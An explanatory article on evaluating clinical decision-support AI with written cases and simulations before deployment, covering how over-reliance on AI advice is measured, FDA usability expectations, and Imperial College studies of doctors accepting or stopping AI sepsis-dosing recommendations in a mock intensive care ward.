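# Testing medical AI with simulations and written cases before it is used on patients

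## What simulation and written-case studies are, and what they measure

Simulation and written-case studies are experiments in which people use a medical tool on cases from written descriptions, scripts or old records instead of on current patients. Researchers run them to find out how a tool changes people's decisions before a wrong decision can harm anyone. Most of the tools are clinical decision support, which is software that takes in information about a patient and gives a clinician a warning, a likely diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Older systems apply fixed rules, while newer ones use machine learning, in which a program learns rules from past records, or the large language models behind chatbots. With nearly all of these tools, a person reads the output and makes the decision, so the experiments measure the person and the tool together.

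### Why accuracy on stored data is not enough

Developers usually begin by running a model on stored records and counting how often its output matches the known answer. This measures the model's accuracy on its own, which doesn't determine how accurate a doctor will be when using it. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor without it is right in 80, and the tool is right in all 20 cases the doctor gets wrong. A doctor who accepts the tool's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong gets all 100 cases right. A doctor who rejects the same tool's advice in the 20 cases that needed it and accepts it in the 10 where it is wrong gets 70 right.

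Experimental results vary too. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that AI advice improved clinicians' decisions in some cases but not others, often for unclear reasons.

In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues describe a chain of steps from tool to patient. A clinician uses the tool, receives information from it, makes a decision and perhaps changes the patient's care, and the patient may then do better. A test on stored data measures the quality of the information. A simulation can measure the steps up to the clinician's decision and intended care, which researchers score against guidelines or an expert answer. It cannot measure the patient's outcome because no real patient is treated.

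An alert can be accurate without improving patients' outcomes. One example is an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, that used a simple rule rather than AI. Software compared each patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, with earlier values, and showed the doctor a pop-up when the rise met the international definition. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients in six US hospitals to the alert or to usual care. Judged by that definition, the rule was wrong for only 11 of the 6,030 patients, because of laboratory errors. Yet 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group died, needed dialysis or got worse within 14 days. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert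 group died, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group.

Wilson and colleagues could not explain those deaths. Extra intravenous fluid, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not account for the difference. They call the finding hypothesis generating, and they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, later pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no lower mortality with such alerts, though kidney injury progressed in fewer patients. So the harm may not recur elsewhere. The lack of benefit in the trial itself is more certain. Doctors changed treatment only slightly in response to the alert. For instance, they ordered an intravenous fluid drip for 38.4% of patients with the alert, compared with 34.8% without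 it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, added a bundle of recommended care to the alert in a trial of 2,208 adults and also found that treatment changed but outcomes did not improve.

Before any hospital switched the alert on, a written-case study could have shown what doctors would order when they saw it, though it could not have counted deaths.

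### The kinds of study, from paper to the real ward

A vignette is a written patient case, sometimes with images or test results, on which a participant makes a decision. Participants can work online, everyone sees the same case, and researchers can change only one detail, such as the tool's advice. Lyell and colleagues argue that a simulated task needs only the essentials of the real one, provided that participants have the information and tools they would expect at work and that clinical experts have checked the cases and the model answers. Vignettes leave out interruptions and the work of finding the facts, since somebody has already decided which symptoms to mention.

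In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of past images, often both with and without AI. The images come from real patients, the correct diagnosis is usually known from a biopsy or later follow-up, and reading an old mammogram is close to a radiologist's ordinary work. But experts' time is expensive and most people who go for screening are healthy, so researchers generally build an enriched case set, with far more disease than occurs in practice. Readers may search differently when a third of the images show cancer than when only a few in a thousand do.

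Patient actors, also called standardised patients, present a scripted illness the same way to each participant. They make conversation part of the test, because the participant has to ask the right questions and can be misled by a vague or worried answer. Researchers must write the scripts, train the actors and pay for every consultation. The range of illnesses is limited because an actor can describe chest pain but cannot produce an abnormal heart sound.

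High-fidelity simulation stages a clinical encounter in a realistic room, with a mannequin, working monitors and people playing staff. This adds time pressure, because the blood pressure on the monitor can fall while the doctor reads the tool's advice. A nurse may also question the order. These studies tend to be small because each session needs a room, equipment and technicians but yields few decisions.

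An in situ simulation runs in a real workplace, such as an emergency department, with its usual staff and equipment. It can expose problems that would not appear in a laboratory, like a screen that faces away from the bed or a login that expires during an emergency. But it takes staff and space away from real patients, and it may have to be cancelled if the shift is busy.

More realistic tests produce fewer decisions in the same time and give researchers less control. The antibiotic experiment described below collected 504 decisions in about 21 hours of participants' case time, while a team in a mock ward may take half an hour to make a handful. A more elaborate setting is also not always more realistic. A well-made screen task may be closer than a mannequin to the work of a radiologist or a doctor answering messages, because that work consists of reading a screen.

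### One vignette experiment, step by step

Hospitals often start antibiotics through a drip, which works fast while doctors are still unsure what the infection is. Once the patient is stable, tablets are often equally effective, according to *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, which describes an AI model that advises when to switch. Doctors often switch late. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) reports that 19% of patients in England stay on intravenous antibiotics despite meeting the criteria for switching.

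*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (Bolton, Wilson, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI decision support affects prescribers. The researchers recruited through personal networks and the British Infection Association's email list, and 42 clinicians (26 consultants and 16 doctors in training) from 23 UK hospitals completed the study between April and August 2024. Each began with an interview about prescribing and AI.

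The clinicians then opened a web application with 12 vignettes, each about a patient on intravenous antibiotics, and decided whether the patient could switch to tablets. The researchers had divided the clinicians into two groups, so that each case came with AI support for one group and without it for the other. According to HealthManagement.org's *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, everyone saw the patient's data and a national decision aid for switching. Those with support also saw recommendations from the AI and from a second tool based on guidelines, and could open further pages that explained the advice. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong in some cases. After the last case, participants filled in questionnaires about the system.

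Clinicians with and without AI support made similar decisions in most vignettes. They took 148.5 seconds a case on average, with no significant difference between the groups, and often stuck to their own view when the AI was wrong. The clearest effect came in one case where both tools advised against switching, as the patient's real doctors had decided. Most clinicians without support chose to switch, while most with support chose not to. Where Bolton and colleagues found a significant difference, the odds of switching with support were 0.13 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). These figures would result if 15 of 21 clinicians switched without support and 5 of 21 switched with it.

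That shift needs careful interpretation because the "right" answer was what doctors had recorded at the time, and doctors as a group switch too late. A tool that mainly persuades people to wait could score well against that record while prolonging the habit it is meant to correct.

Participants also misjudged their own behaviour. Half disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, although decision support lowered the odds of switching across the 504 decisions as a whole. Participants opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time. Researchers would have missed both facts if they had used only a questionnaire.

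CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, a summary by the research network behind the study, argues that the way clinicians handled wrong advice challenges fears of over-reliance. The study supports this less strongly than the summary suggests. Each case compared two groups of about 21 clinicians, so the advice would have had to change the decisions of roughly a third of a group for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers also recruited volunteers partly through their own contacts and an infection society. A third of the volunteers specialised in infectious diseases, so a tired junior doctor on a general ward may be easier to mislead than they were.

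### Measuring how far people rely on advice

Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, is a common cause of over-reliance, though people can also check carefully and still be persuaded by wrong advice.

Researchers measure over-reliance by seeing whether people catch a tool's wrong advice. Because a good tool gives little wrong advice, researchers insert wrong outputs on purpose, called seeded errors. Lyell, Susanto and Magrabi (2025), in *Using simulated clinical decision-making to evaluate the benefits of AI tools*, point out that testing such errors on patients would be neither feasible nor ethical.

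The chest X-ray experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how over-reliance can be calculated. They gave 34 senior medical students nine cases each: three with correct advice, three with incorrect advice and three with none. The researchers had written all the "AI" findings in advance. Students diagnosed 60% of cases correctly without advice, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice. The 11-point fall with incorrect advice is the estimate of over-reliance. It is a better measure than the number of wrong answers given after incorrect advice, because students got 40% of cases wrong even without advice. According to the team's slides from MEDINFO23 (2023), a medical informatics conference, the rise with correct advice was statistically significant but the fall with incorrect advice was not (p = 0.19). The researchers had warned students that the tool was sometimes wrong and that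 they should always double-check it, which probably kept the fall small.

Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. If e is the share of cases with wrong advice, the students' expected accuracy is 81% × (1 − e) + 49% × e, which stays above the unaided 60% until the tool is wrong in about two cases out of three. This calculation assumes that students would keep trusting a tool that was wrong so often, and it counts a missed collapsed lung the same as a missed bruise. Still, students can clearly rely too much on a tool and benefit from it overall. The advice was wrong by design in half of the cases that included any, so the study does not measure how often a real tool errs in use.

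Where the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a doctor first chooses a dose of 0.10, the AI recommends 0.30, and the doctor settles on 0.15. The doctor has moved 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, 1 means the doctor adopted it in full, and a negative value means the doctor moved away from it. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and if the two are very close, a small adjustment produces a huge weight, so researchers have to drop or cap such cases. The weight also doesn't show whether the doctor was right to move, since 0.9 could reflect over-reliance on a dangerous recommendation or good judgment in following a correct one.

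For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is the share of people who change their answer after the AI disagrees with them. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 primary care physicians a case of a patient with psychiatric symptoms and varied what the AI recommended. The physicians changed their decisions significantly more often when the AI contradicted their first assessment, especially when it recommended treatment. In the antibiotic study, the AI's influence was towards leaving treatment unchanged, and a single average for "influence" would hide the direction of the effect in both studies.

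### Asking twice, or comparing separate groups

Weight of advice and the share of changed answers both require a before-and-after design, in which the participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. Each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between doctors affect the results less and a smaller sample can be enough. Researchers can also see who changed their answers and whether they went from right to wrong.

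Asking doctors for a first answer makes the test less like practice, where the advice is often on the screen before the doctor has formed a view. A doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis has thought the case through and may be reluctant to change it, so the test can understate how strongly the tool would influence a doctor who sees its output at once. The test can also overstate the tool's influence, because being asked again hints that the first answer was poor, and a second look may improve a decision even without the advice. A comparison group that answers twice with no advice in between would separate these effects from the effect of the advice.

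Randomising participants into separate groups avoids these problems. One group decides with the tool and another without it, as would happen if some hospitals bought it and others did not. This design needs more participants because differences between people add noise to the comparison, and it cannot show which participants changed their decisions because of the tool.

Many experiments give each participant some cases with advice and others without. This can cause carry-over, where what a person learns from the tool in one case affects how they handle the next. A doctor whom the AI has twice reminded to check kidney function may check it unprompted in a third case without the AI, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. Randomising the order spreads this effect across the cases but does not remove it. Carry-over can also affect trials on real patients. Wilson and colleagues enlarged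 their kidney trial by 20% because the same doctors treated patients with and without alerts, and might apply what they learned from the alerts to the patients without them.

### Wyatt's case for testing decisions before a trial

In *Improving the impact of AI in practice*, Jeremy Wyatt (2024), an emeritus professor of digital healthcare at the University of Southampton, says most developers mistakenly believe that the only step after checking a model's accuracy is a randomised trial. Such a trial is slow and expensive. The hospital must connect the tool to its patient records, match clinical codes and get the software through security checks. The result may then be negative because of clumsy wording that a small edit would have fixed.

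Older research is consistent with the complaint. The textbook chapter by Friedman, Wyatt and Ash (2022), *From Study Questions to Study Design*, sorts evaluations into types, ranging from laboratory tests of how a tool functions to studies of its effect on the health problem. *A review of measurement practice in studies of clinical decision support systems* applied an earlier version of this scheme to 391 studies published from 1998 to 2017. It counted 210 studies of users' behaviour in the field and 150 of effects on the health problem. The other 31 (8%) covered all the remaining types, including laboratory tests of users' decisions.

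Wyatt's missing step is a vignette study in which users answer questions about a case, see the AI's output and answer again. It is quick and cheap, and researchers can ask users what they thought of the advice. It does not need a working AI, since someone can write the advice by hand, as the researchers did for the chest X-rays. Before building a tool, developers can therefore find out whether a perfect version of it would change anyone's mind.

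Researchers can also use simulations and written cases to compare ways of presenting the same advice. *Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (Scott, Shah and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 24 junior doctors each completed 30 simulated prescribing tasks. For each task, the software randomly showed a modal alert, which blocks the screen until the doctor responds, a non-modal alert, which appears without stopping the work, or no alert. The odds of a prescribing error were 11.6 times as high with no alert as with a modal one (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 22.3), and 3.2 times as high with no alert as with a non-modal one (1.9 to 5.3). Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) used a scenario-based test to compare new wordings of drug-interaction warnings with the standard text. Physicians overrode some of the new wordings less often, including one that cited an expert's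 endorsement along with data.

The alert experiment illustrates both the strength and the weakness of the method. Its 720 tasks were enough to rank the formats clearly, which would have taken a large and disruptive trial on the wards. But the doctors saw the alerts in a short series of test tasks, whereas hospital staff see alerts for years, many of them trivial, and learn to dismiss them. The kidney alert was also an interrupting pop-up, and on real wards it changed doctors' orders by a few percentage points.

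Wyatt's last argument is that a vignette study can help researchers decide how large a later trial should be. To work out how many patients they need, researchers must assume a size for the effect. Wilson and colleagues expected 24.5% of usual-care patients to have a bad outcome, set a reduction of one fifth as worth detecting, and calculated that they needed 2,512 patients per group, which they then increased by 20%. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because that number varies with the inverse square of the difference. A vignette study can give researchers an estimate of the effect to use instead of a guess, at least when the trial's main outcome is a decision. But if attentive volunteers in the vignette study respond twice as strongly as busy staff will, the trial will have about a quarter of the patients it needs.

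Simulations and written-case studies are most useful for catching failures early. If doctors misread or ignore an AI's advice in a quiet study setting, the advice probably needs rewriting before anyone pays for a trial. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because people may not act in practice as they answer on paper. These studies may also make over-reliance on the AI look rarer than it is, since a participant with one case and no distractions has time to check the advice.

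### What the US regulator asks for

Regulators use simulation for a narrower purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects makers of medical devices, including some decision-support software, to show that the intended users can operate them without serious mistakes. The current version of its advice, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), dates from August 2026. It updated definitions and paperwork but kept the core expectations for testing unchanged since 2016, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

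Under those expectations, as the FDA set them out in 2016, participants must represent the real users, and the interface must be the final design. Conditions must be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use, with dim light, alarms or distractions where these matter. Participants must perform every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or skipped. They may not think aloud, because people do not do so at work. The general minimum is 15 participants from each distinct user group.

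Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. A mistake that one user in ten makes has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, but a mistake that one in fifty makes has only a 26% chance. A sample that small cannot give a useful estimate of how often doctors follow wrong advice.

Companion guidance in force since August 2026 explains when a manufacturer should submit the results of such tests. In FDA's public session on the guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the interface, users or labelling, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary, with no new user test. This is reasonable for mistakes in operating the software, but it doesn't address the possibility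 that doctors check a tool less carefully as its errors become rarer.

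## Sepsis drug doses: from written cases to a simulated intensive care ward

A group at Imperial College London has studied how intensive care doctors choose drug doses for patients with sepsis, first using written cases on a computer and later in a more realistic simulation at the bedside of a mannequin. In both experiments, the doctors saw doses presented as an AI's recommendations. The first experiment used a real AI, but the researchers invented the one in the second.

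### A decision with no agreed right answer

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Blood vessels widen and leak, and blood pressure can fall so low that the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors raise blood pressure mainly by giving fluid through a drip, which adds to the volume of blood, or a vasopressor such as noradrenaline, which tightens the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill the patient.

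According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the traditional routine is to aim for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight (2.1 litres for a 70 kg adult), and start a vasopressor if the pressure stays too low. Doctors now dispute both the single target and the balance between fluid and vasopressors, and trials have not settled the matter. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes one trial in which giving less fluid in intensive care did not lower mortality. In another, patients who got less fluid and earlier vasopressors died about as often as those who got more fluid. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* is the protocol for a further trial comparing these two approaches.

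Even a clear trial result would be an average over many patients. A doctor treating one patient never finds out what a different dose would have done. So researchers cannot mark these doses right or wrong, as they could the students' answers on chest X-rays. They can measure how much advice changes the dose a doctor chooses, and whether doctors reject doses that nearly every specialist would call dangerous.

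### The AI Clinician

The AI in the first experiment was the AI Clinician, which Imperial researchers published in 2018. They built it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the best results over a series of decisions. The version in the experiment was trained on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis in Boston intensive care units, divided into four-hour blocks. The program sorts patients with similar measurements into 750 groups. For each group, it compares 25 dose combinations (five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor) and recommends the one with the best estimated outcome.

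The estimate is the weak point. Nobody had followed the program's advice, so its developers had to work out from old records what would have happened if someone had. A common method gives each past patient a weight w, which is larger the more closely the doctors' choices happened to match the program's, and then averages the outcomes R:

estimated value = sum of (w × R) ÷ sum of w

Here R is 100 for a patient who survived and −100 for one who died. If few patients happened to get treatment like the program's, a handful determine the result. The doctors' reasons for choosing a dose can also bias it. If they gave large doses to patients who looked especially ill, and nobody recorded how the patients looked, large doses will seem deadlier than they are. Nguyen and colleagues report that patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice had the lowest mortality, but the same objection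 applies to that finding.

Imperial researchers also used stored data to look for dangerous advice. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, they defined four hazardous dosing scenarios and counted how often the AI and the patients' real doctors contributed to each. The AI made fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors in three scenarios, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. These results are somewhat reassuring about the program, but they don't show what a doctor would do on seeing a dose that looks wrong.

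### Written cases: 86 doctors and four kinds of information

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recruited 86 intensive care doctors: 31 consultants, 42 registrars and 13 more junior doctors. Each worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. The screen showed the patient's measurements much as a British hospital record does, and the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Each case took about 80 seconds.

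The researchers drew the cases from 24 real patients and varied what else was on the screen. In the baseline condition, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the second, they also saw a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. In the third, they saw the AI Clinician's recommended doses, and in the fourth, those doses with an explanation listing the five measurements that best matched the patient to the AI's group. Each doctor worked under all four conditions but with different patients in each, so the study compared doctors who saw the same patient with different information.

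With the AI's advice on the screen, fluid doses differed from the baseline by an average of 90 ml an hour, and vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. With the explanation added, the differences were 85 ml and 0.05 micrograms. Both sets of differences were statistically significant. With other doctors' doses, the differences were 70 ml and 0.04 micrograms, and were not statistically significant. The AI and the other doctors recommended different doses, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice's source from the effect of the dose recommended, and does not show that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues.

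The 90 ml figure may also overstate the effect of the advice. The measure ignores direction, so a dose 50 ml above the baseline average and one 50 ml below it both count as 50. Ordinary disagreement between doctors would therefore push the figure above zero even if the advice had no effect. The doctors did not give a first answer before they saw the advice, so the researchers could not calculate the weight of advice.

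The advice made doctors' prescriptions vary more when the recommended dose was higher than the doses they chose unaided, and less when it was lower. A hospital that bought such a tool to make treatment more uniform might therefore make it less uniform for some patients.

The explanation made no measurable difference. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations were also unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The recommendation alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go, or the explanation may have been too crude. Some doctors commented that the measurements it listed made no physiological sense. An AI that finds patterns doctors do not know about will tend to have this problem, because an accurate account of its reasoning will look implausible to them.

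### How doctors use part of a recommendation

Average shifts do not show how an individual doctor uses the advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records and chose four patients for whom its advice differed from what most doctors had done in similar cases. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one large American hospital system to think aloud while deciding whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged each patient's fluid and vasopressor. The first case came without AI advice, the second with a plain recommendation, the third with an explanation, and the fourth with a ranked list of alternatives.

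Participants agreed with the AI on both drugs in about 42% of decisions when they could see its advice, compared with 33% when they could not. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference was about two decisions, and by this measure the advice had little effect.

The recordings, however, show that seven of the 24 ignored the AI throughout, while two accepted at least part of its advice every time. Three either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they felt. The other 12 did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They took the advice on fluid but rejected it on vasopressors, agreed with the treatment but changed the amount, or decided to give the fluid first and reconsider the vasopressor in an hour or two.

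Counting only full agreement misses nearly all of this. Participants also matched the majority choice of the senior doctors less often with AI advice (50% of decisions) than without it (63%). But of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the majority choice, only 6 matched the AI completely. Neither difference was statistically significant, and participants always worked without AI first, so practice and tiredness could have contributed. Still, the pattern suggests that AI advice can lead a doctor to a treatment that neither the AI nor the doctor's peers would have chosen. A safety test of the AI's own recommendations would not cover that treatment.

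Explanations again changed participants' opinions of the AI more than their decisions. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with an explanation, but did not follow it more often. Eleven of the 24 said they wanted information that neither they nor the AI had, such as an ultrasound scan or the result of raising the patient's legs to see whether the blood pressure responds. One said that if the AI disagreed with them, they would walk into the room and do those tests, which a written case does not allow.

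### The mock ward, step by step

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, recruited 38 intensive care doctors to make the decision in a simulation suite at Imperial. The room had a mannequin that doctors could examine, a monitor with working alarms, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave standard answers to questions.

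Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis in turn, as on a ward round. The doctor first assessed the patient and stated a dose of fluid and of noradrenaline for the next hour. They also rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. A large screen by the bed then showed the AI's recommended doses and four kinds of explanation. The doctor said how far they agreed with the AI, and then again stated doses, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted another opinion.

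The last question was whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers added it to distinguish doctors who only preferred a different dose from those who thought the AI's dose would hurt the patient.

The researchers, not an AI, had written all the recommendations. Each doctor saw four safe and two unsafe ones, which gave 152 safe and 76 unsafe trials. The unsafe recommendations were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. In an earlier test of the cases with other intensive care doctors, 93% of their judgments agreed with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The first recommendation was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the tool.

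### What the doctors stopped

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). So they could clearly tell the two apart, but they still let about one in six unsafe recommendations through.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe advice. This includes cases in which the doctor did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would probably have stopped it. The abstract compares this with 29% for safe recommendations, which counts only doses that doctors stopped, so the two figures measure different things. Doctors asked for a senior opinion in 36% of trials with safe advice, so the matching figure for safe recommendations must be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often a doctor both stopped the dose and asked for help.

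Asking for help is also weak evidence that a doctor has noticed an error. Doctors wanted another opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice. The share rose to 57% after unsafe advice, which suggests that the dangerous doses worried some of them. But many of these doctors would have called a colleague anyway, so the 83% is the better measure of what they caught themselves.

Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for another opinion far more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations on their own (79% compared with 83%), but slightly more when requests for help were counted as well (94% compared with 91%). Neither of these differences was statistically significant. If juniors are safe mainly because they ask for help, their safety depends on a colleague being available. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues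 (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a small group of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about the AI Clinician. One doctor, in the first year after qualifying, said that on a night shift, with fewer colleagues around, they would follow the AI only if its advice was sensible and agreed with their own view, and would still prefer a colleague's opinion.

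### Doctors who rejected the advice could still move towards it

In 105 of the 228 trials (46%), doctors changed at least one dose after seeing the AI's advice. After safe advice, fluid doses changed by an average of 80 ml an hour and vasopressor doses by 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After unsafe advice, fluid doses changed less, by 40 ml an hour, but vasopressor doses changed more, by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

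That last number is twice the usual disagreement between colleagues. Before they saw any advice, the doctors whose eye movements the team recorded differed from the group's average vasopressor dose by about 0.04 micrograms. In this subgroup, final vasopressor doses were still 0.30 micrograms away from the unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.04 from the safe one. If the shifts were all towards the advice, doctors moved about a fifth of the distance in both cases (0.08 out of 0.38, and 0.01 out of 0.05). This calculation is rough because it combines averages from the full group and the subgroup, but it agrees with the researchers' own analysis, which found no significant difference in the weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations.

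Bad advice may therefore do some harm even when a doctor recognises it as bad, because an extreme recommendation shifts the doctor's own choice of dose towards it. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for a second opinion, which may limit the harm.

### A nurse who argues for the machine

In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse then tried to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI. The nurse had three scripted attempts, which mentioned the technology's benefits, its limits and the legal position. In 95% of these trials, the doctor did not change their mind. Two doctors, both junior, first said they would stop an unsafe dose but then agreed to let it go ahead.

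Two out of 38 is too few to estimate a rate. By a standard calculation, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 17%. The simulated setting could also have raised or lowered the share. A doctor may find it easier to refuse a stranger reading from a script than an experienced nurse they have worked with for years. On the other hand, few real nurses would argue three times for a dose that looked dangerous, and many would object to it themselves. The experiment did show that a colleague's encouragement can undo a correct refusal, which a written case with no colleague in it could not have shown.

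### Where the doctors looked

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, arguing that a doctor who meets a strange recommendation will read the AI's reasons, find the flaw and reject the advice. To see whether doctors do this, the Imperial team had them wear glasses that recorded where they looked. The glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot.

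Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Doctors fixated on each explanation about 94 times in unsafe trials and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often either. They seem to have recognised a dangerous dose by comparing it with what they already knew about the patient.

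Afterwards the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. There had been a similar mismatch between ratings and behaviour in the written cases.

The eye-tracking study is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear. The researchers calculated that, with 19 doctors, they had too little statistical power to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. They also showed the same explanations for each patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who read them carefully would have found nothing that exposed the bad dose. The study measured whether doctors turn to explanations when something looks wrong, and found that they did not noticeably do so. It could not test whether a good explanation would help a doctor who read it. In separate evidence from written diagnostic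 cases, explanations also failed to protect doctors from wrong advice.

### What the rates would mean for 1,000 recommendations

Two of the six recommendations each doctor saw were unsafe. A tool with that error rate would never reach a ward, so the percentages are easier to judge at a more plausible rate. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, and doctors behave as they did in the mock ward.

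| | Unsafe (10) | Safe (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor stops it | about 8 | about 287 |
| Doctor lets it through | about 2 | about 703 |

Of the 295 or so recommendations that doctors stop, only about 8 are unsafe. Sampling error alone makes these numbers uncertain. With the study's 95% confidence intervals, doctors would let through between 1 and 2.5 of the 10 unsafe doses and stop between 208 and 366 of the safe ones.

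The value of the doctors' veto depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When a doctor stops a safe dose, the patient gets the doctor's own dose instead, which is usually fine, and loses only whatever advantage the AI's dose would have had. The veto prevents about 8.3 dangerous doses but also stops 287 safe ones, so it does more good than harm if the harm from one dangerous dose is more than about 35 times the advantage lost by stopping a safe one. That condition is easy to meet when the doses can kill and the tool has no proven benefit. If a trial showed that the AI's doses save lives, the 287 stopped doses would matter much more.

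### Whether the rates would hold in practice

Both rates depend on the researchers' choices, and the 83% is probably too high for everyday errors. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses because specialists can agree that those are unsafe, and they acknowledge that this could inflate the share that doctors stopped. A real tool might more often recommend a dose that is moderately wrong for one patient but would suit another. If only 2 of the 10 unsafe doses were extreme and doctors caught half of the other 8, about 4 would get through instead of 2.

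Errors were also frequent. Doctors saw two dangerous recommendations in less than an hour, and after the first they had good reason to watch for another. If one recommendation in 100 were dangerous, a doctor who read ten a day would see a dangerous one about every ten days, after many sensible ones. As doctors' trust grew, they would stop fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe. If they stopped only 10% of safe recommendations and 60% of unsafe ones, they would block 99 safe doses per 1,000 recommendations instead of 287, but would let 4 dangerous ones through.

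The doctors had no time limit, and those with eye-tracking data averaged 5.4 minutes a patient, with no other patients waiting and no phone ringing. They had also committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway.

The warning about the tool probably affected the 29% most. The researchers told the doctors that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on current patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, the study's registration, shows that they planned this description in advance and chose not to name the AI Clinician. The description was honest about how far such tools have been tested, but it invites doubt. In the experiment with written cases, doctors said that evidence from a randomised trial would influence their use of an AI more than evidence from records. Doctors would presumably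 stop fewer recommendations, good and bad, from a tool that had passed a trial and that their hospital had approved.

The question was also artificial. Doctors said whether they would stop a machine from giving the dose, but the tools under development only advise, and someone must order the dose before the patient gets it. Letting a dose run in the experiment is therefore not the same as prescribing it. Intensive care doctors also do not usually set hourly doses. They set a target for blood pressure or urine output, and the nurse adjusts the drip to reach it. A real patient would respond within minutes, and a nurse who saw the blood pressure shoot up could turn the vasopressor down. In the experiment, each doctor made one decision per patient and could not correct it.

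Most of these differences suggest that doctors in practice would let more bad advice through than the mock ward indicates. But doctors in practice can also correct a dose, which suggests that less of that advice would end in harm. Finding out how these effects balance would require watching doctors use a tool on real patients.

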